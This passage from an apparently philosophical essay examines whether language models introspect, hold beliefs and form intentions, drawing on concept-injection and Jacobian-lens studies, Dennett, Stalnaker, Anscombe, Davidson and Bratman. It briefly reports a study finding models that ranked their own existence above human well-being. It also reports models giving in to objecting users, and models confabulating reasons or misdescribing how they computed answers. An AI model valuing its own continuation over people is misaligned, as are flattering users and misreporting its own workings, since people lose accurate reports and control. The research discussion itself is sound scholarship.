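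The ability is fragile. Some versions of the models with less training in honesty and harmlessness often reported injections that hadn't happened, and models without posttraining reported real injections no more often than they gave false alarms. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. Even a successful report may contain invented details. After a pattern for text in capital letters was injected, the model correctly connected it with shouting, but its remark that the thought stood out unnaturally may have come from the wording of the prompt. In later experiments, openly available models sometimes seemed to notice a disturbance rather than read a thought, since they detected that something had happened but could not identify it, and then guessed common words such as "apple".

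Lindsey also forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally said it was an accident. If he had injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that answer, the model often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern afterwards didn't have this effect. The model's judgement about its earlier answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the text of the conversation.

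Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that current models don't introspect at all. Much of her argument addresses an experiment by Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan, in which a model estimated its own temperature, or how random its choices were, from text it had produced. Zakharova points out that anyone, including another model, could make the same estimate from the same text. Someone who feels hungry doesn't wonder whose hunger it is, but a model that infers a high temperature from text could be wrong about whose temperature it is. Philosophers call protection against such mistakes immunity to error through misidentification, and Zakharova takes it to be essential to introspection.

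This is a good objection to the temperature experiment, but it has less force against concept injection, where the text contains no sign of the injected concept, so another model reading the same conversation could not identify it. Zakharova has two further arguments that don't depend on public text. The first is that introspection needs a subject that persists, whereas only a written record connects one step of a conversation with the next. The "bread" experiment casts some doubt on this, because later answers also depended on earlier activations, but it doesn't show that this dependence is the kind of continuity that makes someone a single thinker over time. The second is that self-monitoring is too common to count as introspection, since a heating system also tracks and reports its own states. Lindsey would answer that introspection requires the model to represent the fact that it has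 a certain thought, though he acknowledges that his evidence for such a representation is only indirect.

Zakharova accepts that models may have rich internal representations. Even if she is right about introspection, a model could reason from one of these to another without being able to report doing so.

### A workspace for unspoken thoughts

The swap of "spider" for "ant" was part of a larger study based on global workspace theory, which describes the human brain. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialised systems outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many of those systems can use it. People can report that information, keep it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, starting with the information the model was ready to put into words.

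They called their tool the Jacobian lens. Let h(ℓ, t) be the activations at layer ℓ for token t. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The derivative measures how a small change at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, either at the same token or at a later one, t′. The average covers 1,000 texts and many pairs of positions, which separates concepts the model could generally talk about from effects peculiar to one text. Multiplying activations by J(ℓ) and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to write at some point. These word patterns make up a small part of the network's activity, which the researchers call the J-space.

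Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. The lens picked out "nine" and then "seven" at later layers, though the model wrote neither number. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for France with the pattern for China and asked about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap made the model answer all three questions correctly for China. Over a wider set of subjects, such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for small numbers.

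These results bear on whether models infer or only associate. An internal state that leads to Beijing, Chinese or Asia, depending on the question, works like a premise that can support several conclusions. The model could instead have stored an answer for each combination of question and country, but that explanation is less plausible when the model has to pass a result through several steps, as it did with 21, 42 and 49.

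The researchers also found a division between reasoning and routine processing. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. The network evidently had other information about the language that it could use for writing but not for answering questions. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space patterns, the model could still classify the mood of a text and judge grammar, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest suppression.

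So a model can produce fluent text without the processing it needs for harder questions. Fluency alone is poor evidence of reasoning, as critics of the Turing test have long argued. The same finding is also evidence that models do more than produce fluent text, because their answers to two-step questions depend on processing that fluency doesn't require.

The lens gives a list of words, but a thought also depends on how the concepts fit together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens doesn't show this. If it picked out "beer", "fridge" and "no", the model might be representing that there is no beer in the fridge, or that there is beer but no fridge to put it in. The lens also misses concepts that no single token names. Hugging Face's write-up *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models.

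Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the human workspace, see close parallels with the J-space. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly, and competing information stays out. Gurnee's team found something similar when they blended the patterns for two countries. Early layers represented the mixture, while later ones mostly represented one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also describe large differences. The brain's workspace can sustain its own activity through loops, but a model passes information forward through its layers and can continue only by producing more tokens. A model also has no body, and its weights don't store memories of a conversation.

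Dehaene and Naccache's theory equates information entering the workspace with someone being conscious of it. Many philosophers think consciousness requires more, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Their results, like those from the experiments on swapped states, written reasoning and injected thoughts, would support a claim about consciousness only when combined with a theory of what consciousness is.

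What a model says about its own experience doesn't settle the question either. When Gurnee and colleagues asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, the models often used the language of experience. Suppressing part of the J-space made these accounts much more detached and mechanical, though still coherent. But it had the same effect when the models were asked to describe the experience of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The suppressed part helped the models write about experience in general, whether or not they had any of their own.

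## Is a system a believer if treating it as one predicts its behaviour?

Ruth's flatmate can predict that she will stop at the shop on her way home if he knows that she wants beer and believes there is none in the fridge. He doesn't need to know anything about her neurons. Interpretationists think this practice shows what beliefs and desires are, and that a system has them if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. If they are right, we can find out whether a chatbot believes anything without tracing its features or changing its activations.

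### Three ways to predict a chess program

The best-known interpretationist, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, distinguished three "stances" from which we can predict what something will do. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) applies them to animals, chess programs and chatbots. Suppose you have just attacked a chess program's queen with a pawn and want to know how it will reply.

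From the physical stance, you would use the laws of physics to work out where the chess computer's currents will flow. This would work in principle, but you would never finish the calculation. From the design stance, you would assume that the machine does what its designers built it to do. You could then expect a legal move, but to find out which one, you would have to work through the program's calculations yourself. From the intentional stance, you treat the program as having beliefs and desires, and assume that it will act rationally on them. You suppose that it wants to win and believes your pawn is about to take its queen, so you predict that it will probably move the queen. You can make this prediction in a second, and you could make the same one about a program with entirely different code.

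Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and over a wide range is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". In his view, having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way, so the beliefs need not exist as separate items inside the system. He gives the example of a chess program that thinks it should get its queen out early. That description can be true even if the program's code contains no such rule.

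Dennett held that the patterns we find from the intentional stance are really there, not just in the mind of the person doing the predicting. Ruth might take the bus to the shop, walk, or get a lift from a colleague, and if the nearest shop is shut, she might go to the next one. Physically, these evenings have little in common. Someone who calculated each of them particle by particle could get every movement right and still miss that they all end with Ruth buying beer. Frankish compares belief, on this view, to a character trait such as conscientiousness. Something in a conscientious person's brain makes them that way, but we can know that they are conscientious without knowing what it is. Representationalists require more than a pattern in behaviour, because they think a belief is an internal state with a particular causal role.

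An interpreter can't attribute beliefs one at a time. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Stalnaker's definitions, which make belief and desire depend on each other:

- A system desires P if it is disposed to do things that would help to make P true, supposing that its beliefs were correct.
- A system believes P if it is disposed to do things that would help to fulfil its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were correct.

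Ruth's trip to the shop fits with her wanting beer and believing the shop sells it, but it fits equally well with her wanting milk and believing the shop sells milk. Her flatmate may have to see what she takes off the shelf to know which is true. The definitions also imply that a system without desires has no beliefs, even if it can recite many facts.

### Does a thermostat have beliefs?

A thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. We could correctly predict this by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. If this makes the thermostat a believer, the view's standard for belief looks far too low.

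Dennett allowed that it may be useful to treat a thermostat as a very simple believer, but he held that an interpreter should not give its beliefs more detail than the predictions need. Frankish reports Dennett's joke that the thermostat believes, at most, that the something is too something. It has no beliefs about rooms or fish tanks, because it would behave the same way if someone put its sensor in a fish tank.

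Dennett also held that we should adopt the intentional stance only if it gives us predictions that we could not feasibly get in another way. The rule "below 20 degrees, switch on" already predicts everything the thermostat does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this condition to be Dennett's way of excluding thermometers. His own remarks are less strict, because he thought that any line between real believers and things we treat as believers merely for convenience would be arbitrary. But the clear cases at either end can still differ without a sharp line between them, just as molehills differ from mountains even though no exact height separates hills from mountains.

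Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, make the test more precise. They say that a hypothesis about beliefs and desires explains behaviour well if it does well enough on three counts taken together:

- Accuracy: its predictions are mostly right.
- Power: it makes predictions in many different circumstances, which we can specify without already knowing what the system will do.
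- Tractability: people can work out the predictions easily.

Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but has almost no predictive power, because we have no independent way of telling when the apple wants to fall. By contrast, a person's desire for coffee lets us predict that they will buy a cup, that they won't want another after drinking several, and that they may want one again tomorrow. A thermostat is more like the apple, since its supposed desire lets us predict only one kind of event.

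The test also separates having beliefs from seeming to have them. Someone who talked to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might think its beliefs and desires explained its replies. Lederman and Mahowald say this person would be wrong, because describing ELIZA as a table of stock responses predicts its replies better, including its mistakes.

Block's imaginary machine, which stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour, is a harder case. Its table would be far too large to consult, so the intentional stance would be the only practical way to predict its replies. An interpretationist apparently has to say that the machine believes what it types, at least for the hour. Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build it, but this doesn't answer someone who thinks the machine would obviously have no beliefs. That person has a reason to reject interpretationism that no evidence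 about how chatbots behave would change.

### Applying the test to chatbots

Frankish tried the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. The chatbot said that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. When asked whether he was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no, and it also said that his bride was in Berdychiv that day. Frankish then described someone called Sally, who loves Balzac and wants to visit the town where her favourite author married, and the chatbot recommended Berdychiv.

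Anyone who attributed to the chatbot the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of all these answers. From the design stance, we could predict only that it would reply as people do in conversation. Frankish illustrates this limit by imagining a model that works in a language we don't know. We could predict that its replies would be appropriate, but not what any of them would be. He concedes that attributing beliefs sometimes fails. In another trial, ChatGPT answered that Balzac had married in Paris, and some replies are too incoherent for any set of beliefs to explain. Even so, he concludes that chatbots have many beliefs by Dennett's standard.

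On one view, associated with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, a language model resembles a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this view can explain even new sentences, since a model can build them from familiar words in familiar ways. The view has more difficulty explaining new names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, became paranoid, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. These facts fit Robespierre, but nobody had called him Marion Starlight, so the model cannot have copied the link between the name and the man.

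The model's behaviour is easy to explain if it intended the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This explanation also predicts that the model should answer 1794 if asked when Starlight died. Someone who thought of the model only as a predictor of words would expect the story to be consistent, but would have to work out whom the name stood for before predicting the date. Lederman and Mahowald say this is evidence of intention only if interpretationism is true. A representationalist could accept that something in the network linked the name to Robespierre and still question whether that state played the role of an intention.

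In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) give a shorter argument for a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from what people observe when they use ChatGPT, for example that it understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then argue that mental states are connected, so a system that answers questions and makes suggestions must also have the beliefs and desires that go with doing so. They say that their argument does not rely on functionalism.

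Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. They answer the claim that a chatbot is "just autocomplete" by saying that a Van Gogh is pigment in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just pigment in oil and so can't be a great painting. They also reject arguments from poor performance, because small children give irrelevant answers, make things up and refuse to explain themselves, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

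These replies remove some bad reasons for denying that chatbots have beliefs, but the argument that they do depends on its starting point, that chatbots answer questions. A sceptic agrees that a correct sentence appears on the screen after the question, but disputes that the chatbot has answered it in the sense that requires a belief. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that a chatbot understands. But people can be sincere and still be wrong, like someone who thinks that ELIZA understands them. Interpretationism at least provides a way to check, which is to see whether some other explanation predicts the behaviour better.

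### One desire, or a part in a play?

On Stalnaker's definitions, Frankish's chatbot can believe things about Balzac only if it also wants something. People answer questions because they want to help, impress or get rid of someone. Frankish finds no reason to attribute such desires to a chatbot. Under the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs, and he argues that informing or comforting people would not meet any need a chatbot has.

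Frankish therefore proposes that ChatGPT has a single desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and must reply cooperatively by the standards of human conversation, which roughly means being informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A user can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this account, ChatGPT wrote "Balzac married in Berdychiv" because it believed that the claim was true and that making it was a good move in the game. It was not trying to get Frankish to believe the claim. Frankish calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs and almost no desires.

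We could also interpret people as playing the chat game whenever they talk, but we don't, because their words are connected to so much else that they do. Ruth says she wants beer and then goes out in the rain to get some. Frankish's argument for a single desire therefore depends on chatbots doing nothing except produce text. The shopping agent also produces text, but its text places orders. If it tries a second shop when the first has sold out, and stops once the fridge sensor detects beer, a desire to have beer in the fridge predicts more of its behaviour than a desire to reply well. The agent got this goal from Ruth, but a goal that comes from someone else can still guide behaviour, as it does when Ruth's flatmate asks her to pick up milk. Frankish could extend the game to include orders and sensor readings, but to predict the agent's next move we would then have to specify the aim of this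 round, which would be to get beer into the fridge.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan thinks of a chatbot as playing a role. A network trained on the writing of millions of people can continue a conversation in the voice of a pirate, a physicist or a helpful assistant. On this view, when a chatbot produces "I believe that Balzac married in Berdychiv", the belief belongs to the character it is playing.

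Interpretationists can answer the objection that an audience can predict Hamlet's lines from Hamlet's beliefs, although the actor doesn't share them. If a fire breaks out in the theatre, the actor will make for the exit, whatever Hamlet would have done. The actor's own beliefs and desires predict his behaviour in more circumstances than Hamlet's do, so for an interpretationist they are the ones he really has.

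It is harder to say what a chatbot does out of character. If a user tells it to stop being a pirate, it goes back to being a helpful assistant. On the role-play view, the assistant is another part, which posttraining made the usual one. There may be nobody behind the assistant with different beliefs and desires. If so, the assistant's beliefs predict the chatbot's behaviour as well as any beliefs could, and an interpretationist has no reason to call them pretend beliefs. The role-play view refutes the interpretationist only if some other set of attitudes, or a purely mechanical description, would predict more of the chatbot's behaviour.

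Shanahan adds that such a system may play a distribution of characters at once rather than a single one. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot writes that it is thinking of an animal, and the user asks several questions before giving up. The program could sample the final answer more than once from the same conversation. If it produced "fox" one time and "badger" the next, and both fitted all the earlier replies, then the chatbot never had one animal in mind. Even an interpretationist would say that its claim to be thinking of an animal was false, because no single choice of animal would have predicted the answer.

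### When the wording changes the answer

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They credit Shanahan and others with pointing out that a slight change in a prompt can make a model behave very differently. If Ruth believes there is no beer, she will say so whether her flatmate asks "Is there any beer?" or "Are we out of beer?" If a system said there was beer in reply to one question and that there was none in reply to the other, attributing either belief to it would predict its behaviour badly.

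A change in behaviour is not always a sign of instability. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a 2024 study in which Mei and others tested two chatbots on the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the second role, the older chatbot tended to make more generous proposals. A person might do the same after learning how it feels to receive a poor offer. A change in behaviour counts against treating the system as a believer when the change in the prompt gives it no reason to respond differently.

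In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they asked about each pair in both orders and combined the results.

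One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers beer to lemonade, lemonade to water, and water to beer. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, so a model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. The researchers also tested whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. They assumed that each outcome x has an average value μₓ for the model, with random variation σₓ² from one occasion to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

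P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Suppose that beer, lemonade and water have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and that each has a variance of 0.5. The model should choose beer over lemonade 84% of the time, lemonade over water 84% of the time, and beer over water 98% of the time. The formula therefore uses some choices to predict others, much as an interpreter does. It fitted larger models better, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They report some disturbing values, including cases in which a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

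An orderly ranking is evidence that models don't answer such questions at random, but it is much weaker evidence that they have desires. Stalnaker defines desires by what a system is disposed to do, whereas these experiments mainly recorded what models chose when asked. If Ruth always said she preferred wine but always bought beer, we would conclude that she preferred beer. It is also unclear how a chatbot could act on a preference for receiving a parrot. A model playing a thoughtful person could produce the same orderly ranking, and so could one that had learned which outcomes people tend to prefer, although Mazeika and colleagues argue that their results reflect more than imitation.

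Their method also removes some instability before measuring coherence. If a model always picked option A, combining the two orders would make it look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its answers didn't depend on them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers across variations of the same comparison, so this can't explain the whole result, but asking one question in two orders is a narrow test.

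Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined a wider set of assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values. These included the assumptions that the values belong to the model rather than result from how researchers set up the test, and that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others. They also tested whether a prompt can reliably make a model represent a particular culture's perspective. They found significant limitations in such surveys and called for systematic checks of whether results hold when the method changes.

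The two studies are compatible. A model could rank 500 outcomes in a consistent order when it has to reply with a single letter, and still appear to have different values in another kind of test. On Lederman and Mahowald's criteria, its preferences would explain its behaviour accurately but with little power, because the predictions would hold only in a narrow range of circumstances. Wording affects people's choices too. Kahneman and Tversky found that people choose differently between the same two responses to an epidemic if the description counts deaths instead of lives saved. We still attribute preferences to people because so much of their other behaviour fits those preferences, and researchers would need to show the same for models.

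Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two defences of models against the charge of instability. One is that behaviour varies on the surface because a model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and writes whatever serves it. If so, answers should change when the user's apparent wishes change, as they do when a model gives in to a user who keeps objecting. They should not change when someone reorders the options, since the order gives no information about what the user would like. A desire to please can therefore explain flattery but not sensitivity to irrelevant details.

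The other defence is that each conversation involves a different agent. One chatbot session has the goal of winning at chess and no interest in poetry, and another has the reverse. This works well for differences between tasks but less well for small changes of wording, because beliefs and desires are dispositions, which concern what an agent would do as well as what it does. If the chatbot would have contradicted its answer had the user instead written "Are we out of beer?", the agent in that conversation lacked a stable belief about the beer.

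### What would the believer be?

If each conversation could have its own believer, we have to say what kind of thing the believer is. "ChatGPT believes that the shop closes at eight" might be about a network, a copy of the network running on a server, one conversation, or a character.

Frankish rejects the abstract network as the believer because GPT-4, as a type of model, doesn't cause anything until a computer runs it. He settles on a physical copy of the model for his purposes, but allows that there may be a case for something shorter-lived, such as the activity in a particular chat session. It is awkward to treat a physical copy as the believer, because it can serve many users in quick succession and might state that a shop closes at seven in one conversation and at eight in another, depending on what each user has pasted in. A single conversation can also move from server to server between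 messages.

In a 2025 paper on what we talk to when we talk to language models, the philosopher David Chalmers introduced the term "quasi-belief" to set aside whether chatbots have real beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whatever else real belief may require. This lets interpretationists, who think nothing else is required, and Searle, who thinks a great deal is, both discuss which system has the quasi-belief. According to Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers considers the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, and the thread of a conversation. In the abstract of a talk, in the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers answers that we are talking to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation.

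Chalmers compares this with the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Several computers in different places may take turns tracking the cart, but it remains the same cart because its contents carry over. Similarly, what the user and the chatbot have written carries over through a conversation, whichever server produces the next reply. The comparison explains how something could last while its hardware changes, but lasting in this way isn't enough to make something a believer, since a cart has no beliefs.

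Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. The objection is fair if the question is whether there is anyone there to talk to. But the mechanics matter more for belief as interpretationists understand it, because they determine which predictions carry over from one message to the next. The mechanics also raise puzzles that don't arise for human believers. A user can copy a conversation and continue it in two directions, so that one believer apparently becomes two. Or a service may switch to a newer model partway through a conversation, which leaves the memory intact but changes many of the dispositions.

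Treating the character as the believer would make sense of conversations that contain several characters. If a chatbot writes a scene between a detective and a thief, we predict each one's lines from different beliefs. But readers do the same with characters in novels without concluding that Anna Karenina has beliefs, since Tolstoy decided everything she says. Unlike her, the helpful assistant can reply to questions no author anticipated. The detective can too, if the user starts questioning him, so an interpretationist who counts the assistant as a believer may have to count the detective as one for as long as the exchange lasts.

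Agents are more durable candidates for having beliefs. The Smallville resident with the Valentine's Day party could keep planning it from day to day because the file of observations and plans outlasted any single run of the model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many agents still start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they accumulate no lasting beliefs. Developers can change this without retraining the network, because it depends on the software around the model.

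On Stalnaker's definitions, a system has beliefs only if they combine with its own desires to guide what it does. The stored fact that shops sell beer, the sensor reading that the fridge has none and Ruth's request for some come together only when the network runs on the text of a particular task. That makes the running conversation, or the agent if there is one, a better candidate for having beliefs than the network alone. It also counts against dividing the beliefs between them, so that the network believes that Paris is the capital of France, because this shows up in nearly every conversation, and one particular conversation believes that the shop closes at eight.

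## What is an intention, and how could one be recognised in a machine?

A shopping agent that tries a second shop when the first has sold out of beer behaves as if it intended to buy beer. But it would do the same if a programmer had given it the rule "if one shop has none, try the next", which few people would call an intention. Telling an intention from such a rule requires an account of what intentions are.

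A person can intend at noon to buy beer and then buy it intentionally that evening. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it implausible that the word "intention" has a different sense in each case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she took our temptation to say that it does as a sign that we are "pretty much in the dark" about the concept. Her own theory starts from the reasons people can give for what they are doing, Donald Davidson's from the causes of action, and Michael Bratman's from plans for the future. Conradie (2014) calls these the three most influential theories of intention, and each suggests looking for something different in a machine.

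### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense of a request for a reason for acting. If someone asks Ruth why she is standing at the bus stop, she can answer that she is going to the shop. If they ask why she is blocking the cycle lane, she may reply that she hadn't noticed. She is then rejecting the question, so she is not blocking the lane intentionally. Standing at the stop and blocking the lane are the same event, so an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. If someone asks Ruth why she sneezed, she can give only a cause, such as pollen. But if they ask why she is whistling and she says "No particular reason", she accepts the question and simply has no reason to give.

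The answers also have an order. Ruth is at the stop to catch the bus, catching it to reach the shop, and going to the shop to buy beer. When she planned the trip, she started with the beer and worked back to the bus. Thompson (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describes this reversal as part of Anscombe's account. Anscombe added that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it. Ruth already knows she is going to the shop, while a detective would have to follow her to find out.

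A chatbot can produce an answer whenever it is asked "Why?", so producing answers can't be the test of intention. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained a sum by describing the schoolbook method, though it had used a different one. Anscombe was also willing to say that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, though cats give no answers. The test is whether the action has the structure that true answers would describe. For the shopping agent, we would want to know whether it queried the shop's page in order to place an order, and whether it has any knowledge of this beyond what it gets from rereading its own text.

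### Davidson's causes

Suppose Ruth has two reasons to go to the shop. She wants beer, and an old friend works at the till. Either reason would make sense of the trip, but she may have gone only for the beer. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson argued that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. A reason, for Davidson, consists of a desire, or a similar favourable attitude, and a belief that the action would serve it. An action is intentional, on this theory, if a reason of this kind both makes sense of it and causes it.

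Researchers can test for this in a machine. If the agent's text contains both Ruth's request for beer and an advertisement for a discount, they can delete one and see whether the agent still orders. They can also look for internal states that play the roles of the belief and the desire, and change those.

A causal link between a desire and an outcome isn't enough to make the outcome intentional, however. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) retells a standard philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan makes Louis so nervous that he loses control of the car and hits a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis's desire caused his uncle's death, but he didn't kill him intentionally. The desire has to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right way is.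 Researchers who change a model's internal state and see the output change face the same difficulty, because the state may have guided the output or only disturbed it, as Louis's nerves disturbed his driving.

Davidson's early theory also explains little about Ruth's intention at noon. She already intends to buy beer, but she hasn't acted yet and may never do so, so there is no action to explain. Davidson later accepted that this kind of intention needed its own account.

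### Bratman's plans

Bratman made it the centre of his theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Once Ruth has settled on buying beer after work, her intention affects her thinking for the rest of the day:

- It poses problems about means. She has to decide which bus to take and whether to bring a bag.
- It rules out conflicting plans. When a colleague suggests a film at half past six, she turns it down without comparing films with beer.
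- It resists reconsideration. She doesn't ask herself at every bus stop whether beer is worth the trip, though she would think again if her friends cancelled.

Desires, unlike intentions, can conflict without anything being wrong. Ruth can want both to see the film and to go to the shop, but she would be making a mistake if she intended to do both at half past six. Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate with one another and with themselves later in the day. Ruth's friends, for example, can rely on her to buy the beer only if she won't reconsider going to the shop.

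To have intentions of this kind, a machine needs some state that lasts from the decision to the act and constrains what it considers in between. An agent without such a state could work out the best next step from scratch each time, and if nothing changed, it would keep choosing steps towards the beer. One could test for the difference by offering the agent something slightly better halfway through. An agent that intends to get beer should usually carry on, whereas one that recalculates everything should switch.

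*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes Bratman's view that forming an intention ends deliberation and that planning the means comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards which actions are worth taking, planning can consist of simulating sequences of actions in a model of the environment and comparing their expected outcomes. A system that plans this way chooses means and ends together, and planning is how it deliberates. People's choices in multi-stage experiments are sensitive to the same factors, such as how likely a first choice is to lead to a good second one.

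This is a convincing account of how a system might reach a decision, and it shows that a machine could plan without intending anything beforehand. Bratman can still reply that if the result has to guide behaviour an hour after the simulation stops, something must store it and keep it from being dropped whenever an alternative comes up. He could also concede that Ruth thought roughly about the bus before deciding to go, because he needs to claim only that she left some details for later.

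### Two bombers

Bratman used two wartime cases to distinguish what people intend from what they merely expect. Terror Bomber plans to kill the children in a school to terrify the enemy into surrendering. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory. He knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door, and has decided to go ahead after considering this. Both men want to win the war, expect the same number of deaths, and drop the bomb.

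The difference shows in the rest of their planning. Terror Bomber, unlike Strategic Bomber, has to work out how to kill the children, so he needs to know when they are at their desks. Suppose each then considers a troop movement that would help the war effort but prompt the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it conflicts with his plan, a reason Strategic Bomber doesn't have. If the children move to another building before the raid, only Terror Bomber will change his target.

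So Terror Bomber intends the deaths, and Strategic Bomber only foresees them. This doesn't settle which of them is more to blame, or whether Strategic Bomber is to blame at all. The distinction can be applied to machines because none of these signs depends on how either man feels about the children. An agent that deletes a file while installing a program may have needed the file gone, or may have deleted it as a side effect. To find out, one could arrange for the file to survive the installation and see whether the agent goes back to delete it.

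### Choice with commitment

In 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put much of Bratman's account into formal logic in a paper called "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". They started with beliefs and goals, where an agent's goals are what holds in the futures it has chosen among those it thinks possible. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* if:

1. it believes that *p* is not yet true;
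2. it has the goal that *p* will be true later; and
3. it will not give up that goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

In Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal to do the action while believing, just beforehand, that it is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. This definition is too strict, because someone buying beer for visiting friends would have to keep trying after the friends had cancelled. They therefore added a version in which the agent may also drop the goal if it stops believing that some further condition holds, such as that the friends are coming.

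Persistence also distinguishes side effects from intended outcomes. Strategic Bomber has chosen a future in which the children die, so their deaths are among his goals in this thin sense. But they are not a persistent goal, because he would drop it if he learned that the blast would not reach the school, even though he could still kill the children some other way.

Ward and colleagues complain that logical frameworks of this kind usually treat intention as a basic notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. The first complaint doesn't fit Cohen and Levesque well, because they define intention in terms of belief and goal. The second is more serious, because Cohen and Levesque's definition can be applied directly to a program whose beliefs and goals a programmer has written as formulas, but nobody writes down a trained network's beliefs and goals.

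### Intention in a causal model

Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts. Roughly, they say an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow regardless, she would have no reason to water them. Terror Bomber would have no need to drop his bomb if the children were certain to die anyway, but Strategic Bomber would still drop his.

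To make the idea precise, they use a structural causal influence model. This diagram of causes and effects has three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, the chance events around it, and utilities, which are numbers that measure how good the results are for the agent. Each variable other than the decision depends on its causes by a fixed rule. Anything random comes from background variables outside the diagram, and a setting is a full set of values for these background variables. A policy, written π, determines what the agent decides given what it observes. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

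By their definition, an agent following policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting *e* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable V in Y a set of settings w(V), such that *e* belongs to w(V) for every V in O.
2. In a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead, there is a policy π̂ such that

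 𝔼[ΣU under π] ≤ 𝔼[ΣU under π̂, with Y held as under π in W]

3. No proper subset of Y, or of any w(V), satisfies condition 2.

Here 𝔼 is the expected value, ΣU is the sum of the agent's utilities, and W is the collection of the sets w(V). "Held as under π in W" means that in the settings in w(V), V takes the value it would have had if the agent had followed π, and in every other setting V follows its usual rule. Condition 2 is the guarantee in the basic idea, and condition 3 excludes anything the guarantee doesn't need. Y can be larger than O because people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone.

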